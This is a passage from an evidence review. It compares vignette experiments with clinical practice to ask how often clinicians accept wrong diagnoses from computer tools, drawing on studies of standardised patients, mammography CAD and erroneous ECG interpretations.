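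These figures don't show who was right the first time, because treatment can dissolve a clot within a month. More than 96% of patients also had no second scan in that period, and the rest are not a random sample, because doctors choose whom to scan again. Later evidence can expose an error only if someone has a reason to collect it, and doctors have no such reason when a wrong diagnosis seems to explain everything.

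Vignettes that supply all the facts probably understate how often software leads clinicians to a wrong working diagnosis, because the software can't influence which facts they gather. They probably also overstate how many of those diagnoses last, because the case ends when the participant submits the form, with no chance to correct the diagnosis later. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether these vignettes understate or overstate lasting wrong diagnoses overall.

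### Direction and strength of evidence

In this table, a vignette "overstates" switching if clinicians at work would abandon right diagnoses less often than the experiment suggests.

| Difference from practice | Likely direction of bias in vignettes | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No real time pressure, interruptions or workload | Unknown. Countdowns raise reliance slightly, but experiments haven't found more switching. | Moderate for a small effect of countdowns on reliance, weak for interruptions, very weak for daily workload |
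| No consequences or accountability | Probably overstates switching, unless fear of blame makes clinicians defer | Weak: comparisons between different kinds of participants, and one trial in which responsibility was only a statement on a screen |
| No contact with the patient | Probably overstates switching for treating clinicians, with little or no bias for those who never meet the patient | Weak to moderate: a large difference among cardiologists, but without random assignment |
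| All information at once | Unknown overall. Vignettes probably understate steering and overstate how long errors last. | Very weak: mostly argument, with one simulation that couldn't isolate the effect |

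## When the same clinicians were measured in tests and in practice, did the results agree?

The differences between a vignette and a clinic may partly cancel out, and researchers can't tell whether they do by studying each one separately. Measuring the same clinicians in a test and at work is more direct. Researchers have done this with American internists, village practitioners in India and radiologists, usually to see whether a cheap test can replace an expensive inspection of real care.

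The answer depends on whether studies compare clinicians' average scores or their rankings. Suppose three doctors score 60%, 70% and 80% in a test. If they score 80%, 70% and 60% respectively at work, the averages agree but the ranking is reversed. If they score 40%, 50% and 60% at work, the ranking is the same but the test overestimated each doctor's performance by 20 points.

A test can also get both the average and the ranking of doctors right without predicting how software will affect them in practice. The effect of software is the difference between a doctor's results with it and without it, and a comparison of unaided doctors covers only the results without it. Conversely, a test that overstates doctors' results by 20 points both with and without the software will still give the right effect. The switching rate is an effect of this kind, so agreement on unaided performance, good or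 bad, doesn't show whether the rate carries over to practice.

### Written cases and hired actors

The strongest evidence in favour of vignettes comes from comparisons with standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to every clinician. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2000) compared the three methods using 20 physicians at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The researchers chose the 20 at random from the physicians who had agreed to take part, who were nearly all of those eligible. In 1997, actors visited the physicians unannounced, presented eight cases covering four common conditions, and reported afterwards what the physicians had done. The physicians also answered vignettes of the same eight cases, and the researchers reviewed the medical records of the actors' visits.

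Each score was the percentage of items the physician completed on a checklist based on national guidelines and expert panels. A larger study followed at four sites, two of them private. Its published abstract, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), reports that 144 of 163 eligible physicians agreed to participate. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) gives the scores from this second study.

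| Study | Actors' reports | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians, two sites | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 116 physicians, four sites | 73% | 68% | 63% |

In both studies, vignette scores were within about five points of scores based on the actors' reports, closer than scores based on medical records. The vignettes also reproduced the expected differences between sites and between levels of training. They were more demanding than a page of text followed by a question. In the second study, physicians worked through the visit on a computer in the normal order, from history and examination to tests, diagnosis and treatment.

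The scores cover the whole visit, not just diagnosis, so a doctor could complete most of the checklist and still name the wrong disease. In the first study, the advantage of vignettes over records was also less consistent when the researchers scored history, examination, diagnosis and treatment separately.

Peabody told UCSF that vignettes are a very precise way to measure an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Close group averages can't establish that, because they would still match if some doctors scored far higher in the vignette than at work and others far lower. In the second study, some physicians only answered vignettes or only saw actors, so the averages don't come entirely from the same people.

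*The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared individual clinicians' scores in the two formats, in primary care clinics in seven Chinese provincial capitals. An actor posing as a patient visited each clinician, who diagnosed the same condition in a simulated patient on a computer at least a week later. The researchers used a concordance coefficient, which is 1 if each clinician's two scores are identical and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. It was 0.37 for taking the history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests.

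Knowing which tests a clinician ordered for the simulated patient therefore did not help predict which tests the same clinician had ordered for the actor. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because one visit is a small sample of a clinician's work. The researchers also matched only 146 scores from 720 visits, and clinicians who completed both assessments may be unusual. Still, the result is a reasonable warning against using a vignette to decide which clinicians are safe with a tool.

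### Practitioners who knew more than they did

In rural India, even the average result differed greatly between vignettes and practice. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 practitioners in the state of Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. All 340 answered two vignettes, one about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and the other about a two-year-old with pneumonia. One interviewer described the case and another recorded the practitioner's questions. The researchers then randomly assigned each practitioner a visit from an actor playing the father of a child with one of the two illnesses. The father came without the child, which is common in India.

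The right treatment for this kind of diarrhoea is oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture of salts and sugar in water. This table compares what practitioners proposed in the vignettes with what they gave the actors. The antibiotic figures are sums of categories that the researchers reported separately.

| | Vignette | Actor's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
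| Diarrhoea: potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Diarrhoea: stated the right diagnosis | 73.8% | 3.4% |
| Pneumonia: antibiotics, with or without other drugs | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| Pneumonia: stated the right diagnosis | 57.6% | 8.0% |

Most of these practitioners knew about rehydration salts but didn't offer them. Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small, because 11.8% treated the vignette patient without antibiotics and 14.8% did the same for the actor. That comparison leaves out practitioners who gave no treatment, 5% in the vignette and 21% in the visits. Some of them may have been right to wait, since a third of practitioners asked the father to bring the child in.

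The diagnosis rows show a different kind of mismatch. Only 6% of practitioners gave the father of the child with diarrhoea any diagnosis, right or wrong, and the average visit lasted 1.6 minutes. Practitioners give a diagnosis in a vignette because they are asked for one, but in these clinics they usually went straight from the complaint to a prescription. An experimenter who counted only changes of diagnosis in these clinics would find almost none, even if software was changing the prescriptions.

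Vignette knowledge scores also predicted individual practitioners' behaviour somewhat for diarrhoea, but perhaps not at all for pneumonia. For diarrhoea, the share of essential questions that practitioners asked the actor rose by 3.3 percentage points with each point on the knowledge scale. For pneumonia, it rose by 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to +3.6.

Jishnu Das and colleagues had found similar gaps earlier, and *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* traces the term "know-do gap" to their work. In one study, actors visited providers in Delhi and reported weeks of cough and fever, a reason to suspect tuberculosis. Researchers later described the same patient to the same providers in a vignette. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, the providers ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test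 62 percentage points more often in the vignette than in the visit. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than in their visits from actors.

American physicians did slightly better at work than in vignettes, and Indian and Chinese practitioners did much worse. This is probably because a vignette measures what a clinician knows, while practice also depends on effort, equipment and incentives. In Bihar, practitioners who worked longer hours asked the actors fewer questions, and the share of essential diarrhoea questions asked was about 16 percentage points lower in public clinics than in private practice. Advance warning is unlikely to explain the contrast with the United States, because the practitioners in Bihar had also agreed to unannounced visits.

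These studies involved no software, but they complicate the idea that clinicians check advice more carefully when a real patient could be harmed. Checking a suggestion means asking another question or ordering another test, and practitioners dropped those steps at work. Ethiopian health workers did the same in *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, where 36% knew the signs of pneumonia but only 20% checked for them. A participant in a vignette can reject a wrong suggestion just by saying that a scan is needed, but the same person might accept it in a clinic with a queue. The gaps of 45 to 62 points come from settings very unlike the hospitals that buy most diagnostic AI, so they are evidence that clinicians elsewhere may also do less in practice than in tests, but not of how much less.

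### Radiologists who reread their own mammograms

Mammography allows a closer comparison, because researchers can test radiologists on the same images they once read for real patients. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists each rate an enriched set of mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had read. The researchers compared the ratings with the original decisions on whether to recall the woman for more tests.

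On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). They also differed less from each other in the clinic (p < 0.01). A laboratory may therefore exaggerate the differences between people, which matters to anyone using vignette studies to learn about the most easily misled participants.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favourable conclusion in New South Wales, Australia. They gave each of ten expert readers 200 examinations that the reader had reported between 2007 and 2011. Five readers reread theirs twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it, with the woman's earlier mammograms available for comparison. The other five worked in the laboratory without the earlier images.

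Soh and colleagues assessed agreement with Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly two readings rank the cases from least to most suspicious. W was 0.72 for rereading in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory with earlier images and 0.69 in the laboratory without them. To see how much agreement was possible, they had five other experts read one of the sets twice under identical conditions, and W was 0.77.

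A W of 0.72 sounds higher than it is, because unrelated readings give about 0.5. With two readings, W is related to the ordinary rank correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated readings and 1 for the same order, by

W = (1 + r) ÷ 2

The formula converts the four values into rank correlations of about 0.44, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.54, though it is approximate when many cases have tied ratings, as they do here. Test results therefore matched clinical decisions almost as well as they matched the results of a second test, but neither match was close. Much of the disagreement between laboratory and clinic arises because experts are inconsistent in their own judgments.

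The two teams also measured different things. Gur and colleagues compared levels of accuracy and the spread between readers, while the Australian team based its conclusion mainly on whether readers gave the same cases similar ratings, so both results could be true of the same radiologists. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided detection software in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which may partly explain their better clinical results. The Australian team gave its readers the same information in both places, except when it deliberately withheld the earlier images.

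Even so, accuracy shifted in the Australian study, and in the opposite direction. Overall performance tended to be higher in the test, apparently because readers found more cancers, although the change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The choice of cases could produce such a rise on its own. The researchers planned each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed but a colleague had caught, although they could not find enough missed cancers for half of the sets. In a full set, the reader's clinical sensitivity was therefore 50%. If a reader taking a second look finds 80% of the cancers found before and half of those missed before, the reader will find 13 of 20, or 65%, without being any more careful in the test.

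A set made up mostly of cancers that the readers had caught would have the opposite bias, because rereading could hardly improve on the clinical results and might easily be worse. Case selection can make readers seem to perform better or worse in the laboratory than in practice even if their behaviour is the same. Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed more cancers at work than in a test, avoided this problem by choosing the mammograms before the clinical readings. But the prevalence of cancer also differed between their test and practice, as it did in the Karolinska study.

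### Similar averages and different rankings

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, examined both averages and rankings. Each of 83 US radiologists read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, which contained either 15 or 30 cancers, and 48 of the radiologists read a fifth set about two years later. The researchers had the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, although 80% of those were by people outside the study. They also had data on how the 83 radiologists performed in their own daily work.

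On the same images, sensitivity was almost identical in the tests (72–83%) and in the clinic (73–83%), so the tests were a reliable guide to how many of these particular cancers the American radiologists would find as a group. Specificity was higher in the tests (62–69% compared with 47–62%).

The tests were much worse at identifying which radiologists performed well at work. For test sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see, the rank correlation between a radiologist's sensitivity in the test and at work was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). For sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero. Earlier studies reviewed by Miglioretti and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 on some measures and none on others.

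The small number of cancers partly explains the weak correlation. A radiologist who finds 80% of cancers on average could easily find between 9 and 15 in a set of 15, and so score between 60% and 100%. Clinical records are also imprecise because cancer is rare. The radiologists with enough cases to assess had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in three years, and some had read only ten. Under these conditions, the correlation would be weak even if differences in skill were perfectly stable. But chance should matter less in the sets with 30 cancers, where the correlation was lowest. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that tests reflect practice better when cancers are few and hard to see, as they are in screening.

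The result also depends on which clinical work is compared with the test. The same radiologists averaged 87% sensitivity in their daily work and 69% in the tests, when the researchers scored the tests against an expert panel's recall decisions. A percentage from an enriched test set therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for a clinic, even for the radiologists who took the test. The 18-point gap doesn't show that radiologists try harder with real patients, because the cases and the scoring standard both differed.

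A more recent study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared 41 screening readers' test results with changes in their real cancer detection rates over time. The tests were intended partly as training. Readers with higher sensitivity in the test had larger gains in detection rate (correlation 0.69), and those with higher specificity had smaller gains (−0.53). One explanation is that the test identified readers who were becoming more willing to recall women. This would be useful to a screening manager, but it would not show that the test measures how good each reader is.

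### Computer-aided detection, from laboratory to clinic

Comparing how unaided clinicians perform in tests and in practice does not show whether a test predicts the effect of a tool. Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography is the best-documented case of a tool that went from promising studies to mass use. CAD programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist will look at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first one in 1998.

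Early evidence favoured computer-aided detection (CAD). Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran a CAD program on old mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, from women who were later found to have breast cancer. A panel judged that 115 of the cancers had been visible enough to justify a recall, and the program marked 77% of them. The researchers concluded that CAD could prevent that share of such misses. But this was an estimate of what the program could detect, and a radiologist still had to notice each correct mark among the false ones and believe it.

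In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, Freer and Ulissey (2001) tested that step on 12,860 real screening examinations at a community breast centre. The radiologist read each one unaided, then looked at the CAD marks and could change the decision. With CAD, cancers found rose from 41 to 49, and the share of women recalled from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Two much larger studies then looked at routine screening. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists.

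| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, adopting facilities: sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither study found a reliable increase in cancers detected with CAD. In the first, radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 after they began using CAD, and biopsies rose by nearly 20%. In the second, false alarms were no more common with CAD. But among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

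Both studies are observational, and the facilities that chose to buy CAD may have changed in other ways too. The seven adopters in the first study were also new to the software. The two studies' results for false alarms differed, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most marks by the time of the second study, or because later programs made fewer false marks. Still, across half a million aided examinations, only a large and unlikely bias could hide a benefit of the size that the early work suggested.

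Freer and Ulissey worked with real patients, so the disagreement isn't simply between laboratory and clinic. They compared a radiologist's first look with the same radiologist's second look. If the radiologist followed the instructions, the second look could add recalls but not remove them, so the number of cancers found could only rise. A radiologist who knows that the software's marks are coming may also pay less attention during the first look. The larger studies compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who didn't, so their results include any loss of attention.

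The rarity of cancer in screening made the radiologist's task harder than the laboratory studies implied. Suppose a hypothetical program marks 80% of cancers and puts an average of one false mark on every examination. In a test set where half of the women have cancer, it would make 400 correct marks and 1,000 false ones per 1,000 examinations. In screening, with five cancers per 1,000 women, it would make four correct marks and the same 1,000 false ones. A radiologist who learns to dismiss marks in screening is being sensible, but will also dismiss some of the four correct ones.

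Favourable tests predicted a better net effect than the tools had in routine use. This doesn't show that tests predicting harm also exaggerate it. The finding covers only one generation of software, and trials of current systems are needed to learn whether it applies to them.

### How much of this applies to switching

None of these researchers showed clinicians the same wrong suggestion in a test and at work, so none of them validated a switching rate. Their results apply more directly to other terms in the harm chain, especially unaided accuracy, c. If vignettes misjudge c by about five points, as the American comparisons with actors might suggest, a forecast changes little. In the invented example of 1,000 consultations, raising c from 60% to 65% increases the number of wrong switches from 9.6 to 10.4. Raising the switching rate from 20% to 40% doubles the number, and agreement on unaided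 performance gives no information about whether the switching rate differs that much between tests and practice.

The Australian rereadings do help researchers interpret the switches they have observed, because they show how much experts' answers can change without any advice. When the five experts read the same images twice under identical conditions, their first and second orderings had a correlation of only about 0.54. In a before-and-after experiment, researchers can correct for such changes by having a control group answer twice without advice and subtracting its rate of right-to-wrong changes from the rate in the group that received advice.

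Ranking clinicians poorly is a bigger problem for deciding how to respond to harm than for predicting the total. A hospital could estimate its average switching rate well and still fail to identify the staff who switch most. A test used to certify clinicians as safe AI users would also often pass the wrong people.

The CAD studies come closest to measuring switching in practice, because they record how decisions changed when facilities introduced the software. In the first study, radiologists at these facilities correctly cleared about 902 of every 1,000 healthy women before CAD and 872 afterwards. If false marks caused the whole drop, radiologists reversed a net 30 of 902 correct decisions, or 3.3%. The switching rate counts only women whose mammograms had a false mark. Assuming half of the women did, the rate would be 6.7%, compared with at least 28% in the study of ear images.

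Radiologists may have missed more cancers when they used CAD. If a radiologist would find 87 of 100 cancers unaided, the odds ratio in the second study implies that the same radiologist would find about 78 with CAD (confidence interval 66 to almost 87). This estimate includes both cancers that the program marked correctly and cancers that it missed.

These estimates can't be used to correct vignette results in general. A CAD mark shows the radiologist where to look again, whereas a language model names a disease and gives reasons for it. Radiologists who see false marks all day have also had far more practice ignoring them than most clinicians have had ignoring a chatbot's wrong suggestions.

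## How often do clinicians accept wrong computer diagnoses in real care?

To measure how often doctors accept wrong computer diagnoses at work, researchers have to review old cases, identify the wrong diagnoses, and check what the doctor did each time. Few records allow this, but ECG records do, because hospitals keep the tracings and experts can reread them years later. Researchers have also tested ECG programs in experiments since the 1990s, so there are laboratory and field figures for the same kind of tool. Most of this software is older and rule-based, and its error rates don't carry over to language models, but doctors using either kind of tool must choose whether to accept or overrule the computer's answer.

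### Wrong ECG readings in experiments

Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave internal medicine residents, who are doctors in specialist training, two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the computer's interpretation only on the first set, and the other group saw it only on the second. Two cardiologists decided where the computer was right. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, summarise the results:

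| | Residents right without the computer's reading | Residents right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 53% | 68% |
| Computer wrong | 57% | 48% |

Right readings therefore raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 9, so the losses would cancel the gains if the computer misread about 63% of ECGs. Wrong readings turned at least 9 of every 57 right answers into wrong ones, a switching rate of at least 16%. Unaided residents did no worse on the ECGs that the computer misread than on the others, whereas physicians in the Japanese trial by Harada and colleagues tended to fail on the same cases as the program. The residents therefore had more right answers to lose than those physicians did when the computer was wrong.

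Lindow and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hillson and colleagues that used simulated cases. The computer's reading made primary care physicians more accurate and cut their reading time by a quarter. But two of the ECGs came with a wrong rhythm diagnosis, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% corrected the other. Two ECGs are too few to tell whether physicians generally defer that much or whether these two rhythms were unusually hard.

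Southern and Arnsten (2009) studied treatment as well as diagnosis in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. At teaching conferences, 105 residents heard about a patient and each took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the rest had no interpretation.

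The wrong interpretation made no significant difference to how residents read the ECG (P = 0.62), but it made them more likely to recommend revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. Of the residents who had seen it, 30% recommended the procedure, compared with 10% of the others (P = 0.01). Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% of those who had seen the wrong interpretation recommended it, compared with 25% of those who had not. Seeing the same diagnosis from the computer may have made these residents surer of one they had reached themselves.

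If Southern and Arnsten had recorded only diagnoses, they would have concluded that the wrong reading had no effect. They used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may be specific to that case, but vignette experiments that record only diagnoses could miss similar effects elsewhere.

Other ECG experiments found effects in the same direction but add little about how often readers switch diagnoses. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), 30 hospital fellows read 100 ECGs, first alone and then with one suggested diagnosis per ECG. Half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Right suggestions raised accuracy, and wrong ones reduced it substantially. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues had 892 people, from medical students to cardiology fellows, read 30 ECGs alone and then again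 with a computer's report. Accuracy improved by a net 15.1%, although reading the tracings twice may have helped.

### False atrial fibrillation at work

The field studies mostly concern atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A patient who is given anticoagulants because of a false diagnosis risks bleeding without the benefit.

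*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), which came from 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%). For 92 of those 382 patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the label. Thirty-nine patients then received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

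The wrong label also led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation in 43 patients. This form comes and goes, so a later normal ECG doesn't rule it out, and the mistake could stay in a patient's record for years.

Lindow and colleagues did a similar study in primary care. They collected ECGs from all 31 health centres in a region of southern Sweden between January and June 2016. The computer had labelled the ECGs of 988 patients as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants. Experts judged the label wrong in 89 of these patients. The error rate was 34% for flutter labels and 7% for fibrillation labels.

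The doctor's own interpretation was recorded in 77 of the 89 cases. Doctors accepted the wrong label in 36 of them (47%) and corrected it in 41. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who gave the right diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, doctors who decided alone accepted 36 of 68 wrong labels, or 53%.

Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the mistake. Ten went to an emergency department, and others had heart scans or further ECG monitoring they didn't need. The table shows patients in both studies at each step of the harm chain.

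| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues | Place in the harm chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the computer's label | 1,085 | 988 | Part of N |
| Label wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) | e, for this label only |
| Wrong label left in place | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) | A mixture of c and s |
| Inappropriate drug treatment | 39 of 92 (42%) | 12 of 36 (33%), anticoagulants only | Part of u: nobody caught the error before treatment |
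| Major bleeding | Not reported | None found among 12 | h |

The Swedish doctors accepted wrong labels about twice as often as the American doctors, but the share of all wrong labels that ended in drug treatment was similar, at 13% for the Swedish doctors and 10% for the American ones.

The percentages in the second row cover only ECGs given this label, which most ECGs never receive, so they don't measure how often an ECG program is wrong in general. The Swedish health centres recorded ECGs from 13,011 patients in those six months, so about 0.7% of patients had a false label of fibrillation or flutter, and about one in 1,100 took an anticoagulant because of one. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) reported that 7.8% of computer readings of all rhythms needed revision, excluding patients with pacemakers. A forecaster could get e wrong by a factor of ten or more by applying one label's figure to all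 ECGs.

According to Lindow and colleagues, Bae and colleagues (2012) found that a hospital's program had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on 9% of the ECGs they studied and that doctors corrected 85% of these errors. Lindow and colleagues describe inappropriate management as uncommon and serious complications as rare in the earlier hospital studies.

*I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post by Smith on a blog for emergency doctors, quotes a 2019 study by Smith and colleagues. Experts reread 500 ECGs that at least one of two programs had labelled atrial fibrillation. The older program was right on 80.2% of them, and the doctors who had checked its readings during routine work were right on 90.0%. On the roughly 99 ECGs that the older program got wrong, the doctors' final readings were right 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 71%). These figures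 imply that the doctors corrected about 61 of the program's mistakes and changed about 12 of its right readings to wrong ones.

### Can the laboratory and field figures be compared?

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Clinician wrong, or wrong label left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, experiment | Residents' readings of ECGs that the computer misread | 52% (43% without the computer's reading) |
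| Hillson and colleagues, experiment | Physicians reading each of two ECGs with a wrong computer rhythm | 76% and 90% |
| Southern and Arnsten, experiment | 105 residents reading one ECG | No significant difference with and without the wrong reading |
| Bogun and colleagues, field | 382 patients with a false label of atrial fibrillation | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues, field | ECGs with a false label of atrial fibrillation | 15% |
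| Smith, field | About 99 ECGs on which the program was wrong about atrial fibrillation | 38% |
| Lindow and colleagues, field | 77 patients with a false label of fibrillation or flutter and a doctor's reading on record | 47% |

Subtracting one of these percentages from another would not give the difference between laboratory and practice, because the studies counted errors differently and involved different groups of doctors. The experiment by Tsai and colleagues counted any error a resident made, even one unrelated to the computer's answer. Most of the field studies counted doctors as wrong only if they left one particular false label in place. The readers in two of the three experiments were residents, while the field doctors ranged from general practitioners to hospital physicians. Treating doctors also knew their patients, which seems to help. The cardiologists studied by Anh and colleagues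 misread fewer of the computer's errors on ECGs they had ordered themselves.

Researchers may not all have identified acceptance in the same way either. Lindow and colleagues looked for the doctor's own interpretation in the notes. In Bogun and colleagues' study, 90 patients had unnecessary tests, almost as many as had an uncorrected label. This may be because uncorrected labels nearly always lead to tests, or because reviewers noticed them mainly when they had consequences. In the second case, the true share of wrong labels left uncorrected was higher than 24%.

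Hospital doctors left between 15% and 24% of false ECG labels uncorrected in two studies, and Swedish primary care doctors left nearly half, so doctors do accept wrong computer readings in practice. These rates differ by a factor of three, so there is no single real-world rate for an experiment to match. The Swedish rate is close to the residents' error rate in the experiment, but this is weak evidence that the experiment predicts practice, because different mistakes by different doctors could easily produce the same percentage.

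### What the doctor would have written without the computer

A doctor who leaves a false label in place may have been misled by it, or may have misread the ECG independently. Field records usually can't distinguish these, because the doctor saw the computer's reading from the start. The observed acceptance rate combines both kinds of case:

acceptance rate = c × s + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the chance that the doctor would have been right unaided, and s is the switching rate, counting only switches to the computer's answer. The new term m is the chance that a doctor who would have been wrong unaided ends up with the computer's wrong answer. Only the first part, c × s, belongs in the harm chain.

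Suppose c is 70%. The 24% acceptance rate in the study by Bogun and colleagues would then fit many combinations of s and m, and the records can't show which is correct. For example, s could be 20% and m 33%, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.24. If s is zero, m is 80% and the computer misled nobody. If m is zero, s is 34%.

A c of 70% is a guess, but a plausible one. In a review of 78 studies described by NEJM Journal Watch, practising physicians interpreted 69% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. These are averages over many kinds of ECG, whereas c refers only to those the computer gets wrong. Still, doctors misread ECGs often enough on their own that much of the acceptance rate could be coincidence. In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, 40% of physicians' first-listed diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion they had never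 seen.

In the formula, c × s can't be larger than the whole acceptance rate, so the field figures give upper limits for it. For false atrial fibrillation, wrong labels made doctors abandon a right reading in at most 24% of cases in the study by Bogun and colleagues and at most 47% in Sweden. Experiments with a comparison group give a lower limit. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, wrong readings lowered the residents' accuracy by a net 9 percentage points, so c × s was at least 9%.

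Those limits come from different doctors and different errors, so they don't show that c × s lies between 9% and 47% everywhere. But a forecaster who assumed that ECG errors change a right reading in 60% of cases would have to explain why doctors in each of the four field studies accepted fewer than 60% of the errors in total.

These limits apply only to the recorded diagnosis. They don't cover effects like the one Southern and Arnsten found, where residents read the ECG as they would have anyway but chose a more aggressive treatment. They also don't cover a doctor who would have misread the ECG without the computer too, but would have asked a colleague if the computer's reading hadn't seemed to match.

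### Errors that nobody rechecked

Researchers studying real care can tell that a clinician accepted a wrong computer diagnosis only if somebody has reread the case. Most hospitals keep both the computer's and the doctor's versions of an ECG report, so it is easy to count how often doctors change the computer's reading, but that count doesn't show whether the changed or unchanged reports are right.

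Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the automated and physician-reviewed versions of 159,630 ECG reports at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They removed the diagnosis "anterior infarct", damage to the front of the heart, from 44.6% of the reports that included it. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, and those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5%.

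Any difference in wording counted as a change, and nobody reread the ECGs to see which version was right. The less experienced group may therefore have missed more errors or made fewer needless edits.

The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, though not steadily. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the fall. Physicians may also have become more trusting, which may also be why radiologists rejected fewer AI flags over time. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, because the same rate of changes can leave few or many errors uncorrected. Suppose physicians change a report only when it is wrong. If the computer is wrong on 20% of ECGs and physicians catch 90% of its errors, they change 18% of reports and leave errors in 2%. If the computer is wrong on 36% and they catch half, they also change 18%, but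 leave errors in another 18%.

The studies of atrial fibrillation avoid this problem for false alarms because experts reread the tracings. But Bogun et al. and Lindow et al. started with ECGs that the computer had labelled abnormal, so they missed cases in which the computer labelled a fibrillating heart normal and the doctor agreed.

Smith describes a patient hospitalized with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose ECG the computer read as normal sinus rhythm. While looking through ECGs on the hospital's system, Smith noticed that it showed atrial flutter and called the doctor in charge, who ordered a second ECG. The computer read that one as sinus rhythm too, and the physician checking it agreed, although Smith thought it probably showed atrial fibrillation. A later ECG confirmed fibrillation.

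Smith plausibly blames the computer for the physician's mistake, but the physician might have missed the rhythm anyway, and a single case can't show how common this is. The 2019 study gives some idea of how often the computer makes such errors. In a separate random sample of 1,473 ECGs, 39 showed atrial fibrillation, and the older program had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 98.7%, or about five missed cases and 19 false alarms. False alarms were more common, but a missed case could leave a patient without treatment to prevent a stroke, so studies limited to false alarms may omit some of the most dangerous errors.

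### A language model in Kenyan clinics

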